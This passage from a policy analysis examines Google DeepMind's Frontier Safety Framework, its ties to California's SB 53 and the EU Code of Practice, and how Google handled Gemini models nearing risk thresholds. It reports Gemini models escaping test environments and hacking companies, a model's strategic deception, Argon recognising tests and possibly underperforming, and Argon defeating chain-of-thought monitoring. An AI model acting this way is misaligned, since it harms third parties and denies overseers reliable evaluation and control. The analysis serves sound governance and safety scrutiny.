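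Two legal questions make it less certain how SB 53 applies to the framework. First, Google DeepMind does not state in version 3.1 that this is the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53. Second, the statute defines a framework as protocols for "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model itself carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Google's cyber CCL covers models that help attackers, so the company could argue that its release rule for such models falls outside the statute. The Attorney General could reply that the penalty applies to a developer's "own" framework and that Google put all of these risks in one document.

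Under SB 53, Google can amend its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Google DeepMind deleted the hold sentence on 22 September 2025, a week before the bill became law. If it made a similar material deletion now, it would have to publish its reasons, though possibly only after releasing the model concerned.

The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because they can be penalised for breaking any firm commitment. There is no evidence that this was Google's motive.

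### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk (roughly, risk of large-scale harm) to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would sign without opting out of any measure. Google is on the European Commission's published list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

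Under the code, signatories may proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The full text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on the unofficial website *Code of Practice*, extends this rule to risks that are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". Before proceeding, signatories must ensure that the risks are acceptable and will remain so, and must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

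This would make a difference in March if Google could foresee that the example model would reach the cyber CCL in May and that its security would then be inadequate until June. Under the code, Google could speed up the security work or slow the training that improves the model's cyber abilities, but it could not carry on past the point where it judged the risk unacceptable. The effect is close to the aim that Google DeepMind dropped after version 1.0, and the code supplies the missing premise about development more firmly than the Seoul text does.

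Google still decides what is acceptable, but the code limits how it may do so:

- **Thresholds:** for the main systemic risks, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.
- **Safety margin:** they must allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, for later gains in capability, and for safeguards that fail.
- **Reasons:** before putting a model on the EU market, they must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a detailed justification for accepting the risks. It must include the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how they decided to proceed.

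The code also leaves less room to justify weaker security by arguing that the marginal risk is low. It exempts a model from the security commitment only if a more capable model's weights are publicly available for download. Under version 3.1's security criterion, two companies with equally poor protection could each cite the other to claim an exemption, but the code does not allow this.

However, the code is not law. Providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. If Google continued training in breach of the code, the Commission would presumably still have to show that the company had broken the Act.

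### What the Commission has been able to enforce

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand measures to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled, as the trade publication etailment reported in *EU-Kommission* (2026).

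These sanctions are much stronger than California's, but they mostly concern a model's availability. None of the powers in these accounts expressly covers stopping training, although a demand to reduce risk might have that effect. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have more time, with enforcement starting two years after that date, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

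So far, the Commission has asked for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one on safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data.

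The Commission did not disclose the recipients, so it is unclear whether Google was among them. It was still reviewing replies in October. Arab48 noted that a request does not establish a violation. None of these accounts reports that the Commission has ordered a company to hold back a model.

### Signs that Google drafted for these rules

Google DeepMind has not said that it wrote versions 3.0 and 3.1 to comply with the code or with SB 53. The conclusion that it did so is an inference from the wording and the dates.

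The link is strongest between version 3.1 of the framework and the EU code. The code's signatories commit to defining responsibilities for risk "across all levels of the organisation". In version 3.1's new governance section, Google DeepMind describes responsibilities as clearly defined and allocated "across all levels of the organization". Both texts call for an early review if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Both also list the possibility of mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

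Material in the code could have come from developers' earlier frameworks, but that cannot explain the governance passage, because Google DeepMind added it to its framework nine months after the code came out.

There are weaker signs of SB 53's influence. The statute covers protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification", and version 3.1 extended Google's security measures to that threat. Both texts also address how a company decides whether it has substantially modified a model. A footnote in version 3.1 links to Anthropic's page on its own SB 53 framework, which suggests the drafters knew of the law, but not that they were writing to satisfy it.

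For version 3.0, the main evidence is that it shares vocabulary with the code and was published seven weeks after the EU rules began to apply. The framework does not fully match the code. The code calls for a change log that explains how and why a company has updated its framework, but the logs in versions 3.0 and 3.1 give few reasons or none.

The public document may not be the whole framework, because signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework but may publish a summarised version. Google may have given the regulator a fuller log or a clearer rule on development, but there is no public evidence that it did.

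### Government review in the United States

Pre-release review by the US government is voluntary. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google "may engage" governments where appropriate, but it does not have to submit a model for review or wait for the results. The government reviewed Gemini 4 Argon, but that review does not commit Google to future ones.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for a standards body within the US government, similar to FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. He made the proposal in an essay quoted in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. According to Business Standard, Hassabis suggested this could later become mandatory. The body would test for cyber and biological threats and for attempts by AI agents to get around safety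 guardrails. It would update its tests every quarter.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the body would evaluate whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". This slightly overstates the problem, because Hassabis wrote that the arrangement could become stricter and include a coordinated slowdown "if deemed necessary". But he did not say which result would trigger a slowdown or what a single developer would have to do after a failed test. If the example model failed its cyber test a month before release, the proposal would leave unclear whether Google had to delay it.

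The timing is also a problem, because a review 30 days before release comes after most of the training. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could avoid review by using a model only internally to build more powerful ones. Aaron Scher doubted that the body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown. thezvi considered the proposal much better than nothing but insufficient, partly because a body modelled on FINRA could come under the influence of the industry it was meant to oversee.

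An unfavourable result from an independent test could still make it harder for Google to justify a release, because its governance function would have to accept the remaining risk despite that result. To limit Google's discretion directly, the proposal would need to bar the release of a model that fails until the developer has fixed the problem and the body has retested the model.

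## What Google did when Gemini models reached the thresholds

Gemini models have crossed alert thresholds since spring 2025, and in 2026 Google could no longer rule out that one of them was close to a CCL. Most of the evidence comes from reports that Google itself publishes when it releases a model. These reports contain much more information about release than about training, which Google could pause and resume without telling anyone.

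### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a trial version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, seven weeks after it adopted version 2.0 of the framework. Staff tested the model against two cyber CCLs, one for attacks a model carries out by itself and one, called Cyber Uplift Level 1, for help to human attackers. The model reached neither CCL but crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

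The main test of whether a model could help attackers was a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve hidden text. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the set had 50 challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve were hard, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of those.

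A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. This is a cautious way to count because a model that rarely succeeds can still be credited with a solution. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and a 98 percent chance within 200. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so the best result matters more than the average. But the number of attempts varies with the model and the challenge, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

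In its later account of the alert, Google DeepMind said it had confirmed that 2.5 Pro was below the CCL, and that it would continue to deploy mitigations against cyber misuse. The account does not mention a hold, although version 2.0 of the framework allowed a response plan to include one.

It is unclear whether the alert came early enough to affect the first release. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a model card, which summarises a model's tests and limitations. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release. When the card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that its lateness and gaps suggested Google had not finished its safety testing. He said a more innocent explanation could be that Google was now waiting to publish results until all its users had the model.

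If the first explanation is right, the public may have been using the model before Google knew about the alert; if the second is right, Google knew and went ahead. Version 2.0 permitted both, because its approval rule covered only the general availability of a model that had reached a CCL, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, still described 2.5 Pro as a preview. Google's reporting did improve, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) places the 2.5 Pro report among the most detailed of that spring.

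### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends more computing time on reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, when version 2.0 of the framework was still in force. Deep Think reached the same cyber alert threshold as 2.5 Pro and was the first to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

The CBRN result was more serious. Google DeepMind wrote that at first it "could not rule out" that Deep Think had reached the CCL itself. Further analysis confirmed that the model had not.

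Google designed alerts to come before a model reaches a CCL, but here the same model set off the alert and raised doubt about whether it had reached the CCL. If further analysis had shown that the model had reached it, Google would have had no warning time. The cyber alert worked much better, coming 18 months before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first model for which it could not rule out an approach to the cyber CCL. However, Google rewrote that CCL in the meantime.

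The 2025 report, unlike the framework, explains what Google does when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. The company designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and will "mitigate accordingly". This cautious approach applies to safeguards and does not by itself delay a release or stop training.

Deep Think is the only known model that Google suspected of having reached a CCL while the framework still had a sentence about holds. Google did not mention a hold in its account of the case, most likely because it considered its safeguards adequate. It has not published the response plan, which would show whether staff discussed waiting.

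### Gemini 3 Pro

Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, two months after version 3.0 removed the hold sentence. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, nearly double the earlier score. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly and counted both.

The old test was now almost useless for measuring further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and had worked with an outside partner on 13 harder challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Based on these preliminary results, Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL.

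The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model could not carry out a whole attack by itself, whereas the CCL concerns help to people. If an attack has four equally laborious stages and the model can do three, it scores zero, yet it saves an attacker who can do the fourth stage three-quarters of the work. Scores for individual stages would measure uplift better than the number of completed attacks does. Outside testers did provide some support for Google's conclusion, finding the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but weaker on hard ones.

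It is also unclear whether Google moved the cyber alert threshold. In one passage, Google DeepMind wrote that 3 Pro "continues" to meet a threshold that the 2.5 models had met by solving six hard challenges. In another, it wrote that the rise to 11 "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which suggests that six was not enough.

The CBRN threshold clearly changed. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it, although the model did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and about as well on a test of virology lab troubleshooting. Google said this was because version 3.0 of the framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company now tried to estimate the harm a model would add, whereas before it had looked mainly at what the model could do.

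Google had some evidence for the recalibration. Expert red teams compared the model's help with what an attacker could get from the web and found that most of the benefit was saved time. Outside testers found the same for trained users, but they found little or even negative benefit for people with less training.

Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial had novices do physical laboratory work, and compared those who could use language models with those who had only the internet. Such a trial measures real-world help more directly than exam questions can. But the results were preliminary, and the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, which is older than both 3 Pro and Deep Think.

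The change made little practical difference because Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place anyway. It would have mattered more if the company had removed them because of the missing alert.

None of the other tests raised an alert. In a study with 610 participants, 3 Pro was no more effective at manipulation than 2.5 Pro. On a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, it remained far below the alert threshold. It solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges. One group of outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances, but Google judged that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was still poor at stealth.

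Google DeepMind judged the model acceptable for deployment because it had reached no CCL. That was sufficient under version 3.0, so the cyber alert did not directly affect the release. Google said it would continue the cyber mitigations, which it assessed "to substantially reduce the risk posed".

### The other Gemini 3 models and a shelved one

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. After that, Google mainly released Flash models, its smaller and faster line.

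In July, when version 3.1 was in force, Google wrote in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* that it had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". It repeated the sentence in August in *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Both cards place it under known limitations, next to a remark about jailbreaks, so it may partly be a warning that the models refuse more requests than before. Google strengthened its safeguards and released both models, which is how the framework is supposed to work when the safeguards are ready in time.

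Google had also planned to release a Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 but never did. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concluded that the company had chosen to focus on Gemini 4, and gave no safety reason. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no entry for 3.5 Pro.

A safety hold could have stopped 3.5 Pro, but so could disappointing results or a successor that was nearly ready. Google released 3.5 Flash in May and three more Flash models by September, but those releases don't rule out a safety hold on 3.5 Pro. A Pro model would normally be more capable and might have reached a threshold that the Flash models did not. Version 3.1 of the framework requires a full assessment only before the first external release, so Google may never have completed one for 3.5 Pro.

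### The break-ins during testing

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's article on Argon. The article does not mention a hold on testing, training or release after the incident.

As in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the harm came from testing, where version 3.1 does not clearly require monitoring or limits on tools.

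Google has since described safeguards aimed at this problem. According to The Indian Express, it hardened the closed environments for Argon by "isolating and sealing them before high-risk training or evaluations begin". Google also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it when necessary.

The word "before" makes this practice stricter than version 3.1, which sets no such condition on training. If an environment is not sealed, the high-risk work has to wait. That wait might last only hours, and Google could drop the practice without changing the framework. It is unclear whether Google introduced it because of the break-ins, since OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents during the same months. Still, the practice is an example of a safeguard that Google says must be in place before certain development can start.

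### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, when version 3.1 of the framework was in force. Google said it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber and biological CCLs and the stealth TCL, the first time it has reported this for several thresholds at once. It described "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models and said it had added mitigations in response.

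That is weaker than Google's initial statement about Deep Think, that it could not rule out the model being at a CCL. thezvi nevertheless read the weaker finding as a model "potentially crossing key thresholds". The difference determines whether version 3.1 requires a safety case before an external release.

Google's preparations look more like those for a model at a CCL. Google DeepMind tested the coverage and robustness of Argon's misuse safeguards. Coverage tests presumably measure how many relevant harmful requests the safeguards catch. Robustness tests examine how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, both for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. A safety case would need both kinds of evidence, since a filter that catches every plain request is of little use if a simple jailbreak gets past it. Outside groups also tested the model independently in all three misuse domains.

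Google uses several layers of safeguards: refusal training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, filtering of the training data, and probes that check the model's internal activity for warning signs. thezvi wanted more detail but noted that Google keeps much of this vague to protect trade secrets.

According to thezvi's summary of the model card, Argon's red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". This suggests that Google has internal release standards that are firmer than the framework's undefined "acceptable" risk. Unless Google publishes those thresholds, outsiders can tell only that Argon passed, not which results would have held it back.

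#### How far to trust the results

Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and thezvi found it unclear how far this affected the results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform to hide what it can do. Google examined deliberate underperformance in a section of its CBRN assessment. When a developer cannot fully trust a low score, reporting that it cannot rule out that the model reached a threshold is more honest than reporting that the model did not reach it.

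Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Google counts this monitoring among its most effective techniques, so the drop in performance is an important part of the protection. If serious sabotage is hard enough that the model has to reason openly to carry it out, monitoring may catch it, but easier sabotage could go undetected. Google says it avoids training the model directly against its monitors, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

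Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from its models, but it also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. Google's engineers already use Argon every day to debug software and design algorithms. If Argon had reached the stealth TCL, the governance function would have had to approve any use that amounted to automating AI research. The published findings do not show whether Google sought that approval.

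#### Release without cyber guardrails

On 30 September, Google gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, which serves governments and selected partners. These defenders and Google's own teams received the model "without cyber guardrails", in Koray Kavukcuoglu's words (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*), so that they could use its full abilities. Argon can find, confirm and repair serious software flaws by itself.

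This response to a model near the cyber CCL is consistent with version 3.1. Defenders looking for flaws need much of the same help as attackers, so a safeguard that refuses attackers will often refuse defenders too. Google dealt with this by controlling who could use the model, so the safety report lists Fairwind among the mitigations.

The governance function still had to accept the risk of this first release. It could have relied on a completed assessment or on the exception for low-risk external deployments. Either way, the argument for the release depended on the defenders being trustworthy and keeping their access secure.

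That argument becomes weaker as the programme grows. Suppose each partner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an employee or intruder misusing the unguarded model. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5 percent. By November, Fairwind had 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. If all of them had the unguarded model, the chance would be about 48 percent, though Google may give it to far fewer.

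### What the two-week wait was

Google opened Argon to subscribers of its paid Pro and Ultra plans on 13 October, as Kiến Thức's *Google ra mắt Gemini 4 Carbon* reports. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety the same day. The 13-day wait could have been a hold while Google completed the safeguards, a staged release planned from the start, or a pause for government testing.

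The evidence for a hold is a statement Google made on 30 September. According to The Indian Express, the company said it would "iterate on guardrails before making Argon available" to developers, businesses and consumers. Putting work on safeguards before the wider release is close to a hold in the ordinary sense. But Google didn't say that the safeguards were inadequate or that its governance function had refused approval, and it wanted to release the model "as soon as possible".

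Google deliberately removed the cyber guardrails from the Fairwind version, so their absence is not good evidence that they weren't ready. Without them, Fairwind users could show what the model made possible but not whether the guardrails would stop an ordinary customer. Google must have used other testers to find that out.

A planned staged release fits the announcement better. Google said from the first day that trusted defenders would get the model first, then paying customers, then a wider public. A company with such a plan has less need to announce a delay, because each group is already waiting for its turn.

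Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release "while we gradually expand access". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* made a stronger claim, that wider release would happen only once testing with US agencies and trusted partners was complete. Version 3.1 of the framework does not require Google to wait for a government, so if Google did wait, the framework was not the reason.

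#### The comparison with Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and again gave it to cyber defenders first (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google released it more widely on 10 November, also after 13 days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

According to Kiến Thức, Carbon uses the same safety system as Argon, with some further work on alignment. If Argon had waited mainly because Google was still building that system, Carbon should have needed less time. But both models waited equally long, which looks more like a schedule. The schedule could be Google's own or reflect how long government testers usually take, since Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon also went through government testing. This inference rests on only two cases, though, and Google may have needed the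 time to adapt the safeguards to a stronger model.

Kiến Thức also suggests a commercial reason, since announcing a model before most people can use it lets Google claim the top of the rankings early. On this view, the 13 days show how early Google announced the model and are weak evidence of how long it held the model back.

Both waits were most plausibly stages of a planned release, during which Google improved safeguards and the government ran tests. Some internal records could overturn this reading. If Argon's safeguards failed a launch threshold on 30 September and passed it just before 13 October, the wait was at least partly a hold. A release plan that already named 13 October would suggest that Google was following a schedule. If everything at Google was ready by 5 October and the release followed the end of government testing, that testing caused the wait. A case in which only one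 condition was met would also help, such as a model whose safeguards were not ready when the government finished testing.

There is no sign of a similar wait in development. Google announced Carbon 15 days after it opened Argon to subscribers. In the Hindustan Times article on Carbon, Kavukcuoglu presented Carbon as proof of "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", with safeguards strengthened "in tandem". A short pause in training could have gone unnoticed, but a long one is hard to reconcile with two frontier models in four weeks.

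Carbon is also stronger than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at cyber work. It scored 54.8 percent on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with Astra's 42.4 percent. On that measure, Google could not easily have justified the release by pointing to an equally capable public model from OpenAI. On control, Kiến Thức reports that serious warnings of misaligned behaviour during internal coding work fell by almost 80 percent compared with Argon.

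Outsiders had little safety evidence during the first stage of either release. The Argon safety report is dated October, after the defenders had received the model, and Google's list of model cards, with entries up to 5 November, did not include Carbon. thezvi wrote that the three largest AI laboratories' practical decisions had so far seemed reasonable, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

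### The cases side by side

| Model | Framework version | Threshold | Test results | Stated response | Anything held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.0 | Cyber alert threshold | 6 of 12 hard cyber challenges | Confirmed that the model was below the CCL; cyber mitigations | No hold reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2.0 | Cyber and CBRN alert thresholds | CBRN CCL not ruled out at first; later analysis found it not reached | Further analysis; mitigations | No hold reported |
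| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold | 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges; 0 of 13 full attacks | Continued cyber and CBRN mitigations | No hold reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (planned for 2026) | Not released | None reported | None reported | None reported | Shelved, with no safety reason reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 3.1 | Approach to the cyber CCL, biological CCL and stealth TCL not ruled out | Red-team results met Google's launch thresholds | New mitigations; unguarded cyber version for trusted defenders only | Wider release came 13 days later, probably as a planned stage; no hold on training reported |
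| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 3.1 | None reported | 54.8 percent on ExploitGym | Same safety system as Argon; trusted defenders first | Wider release came 13 days later; no hold on training reported |
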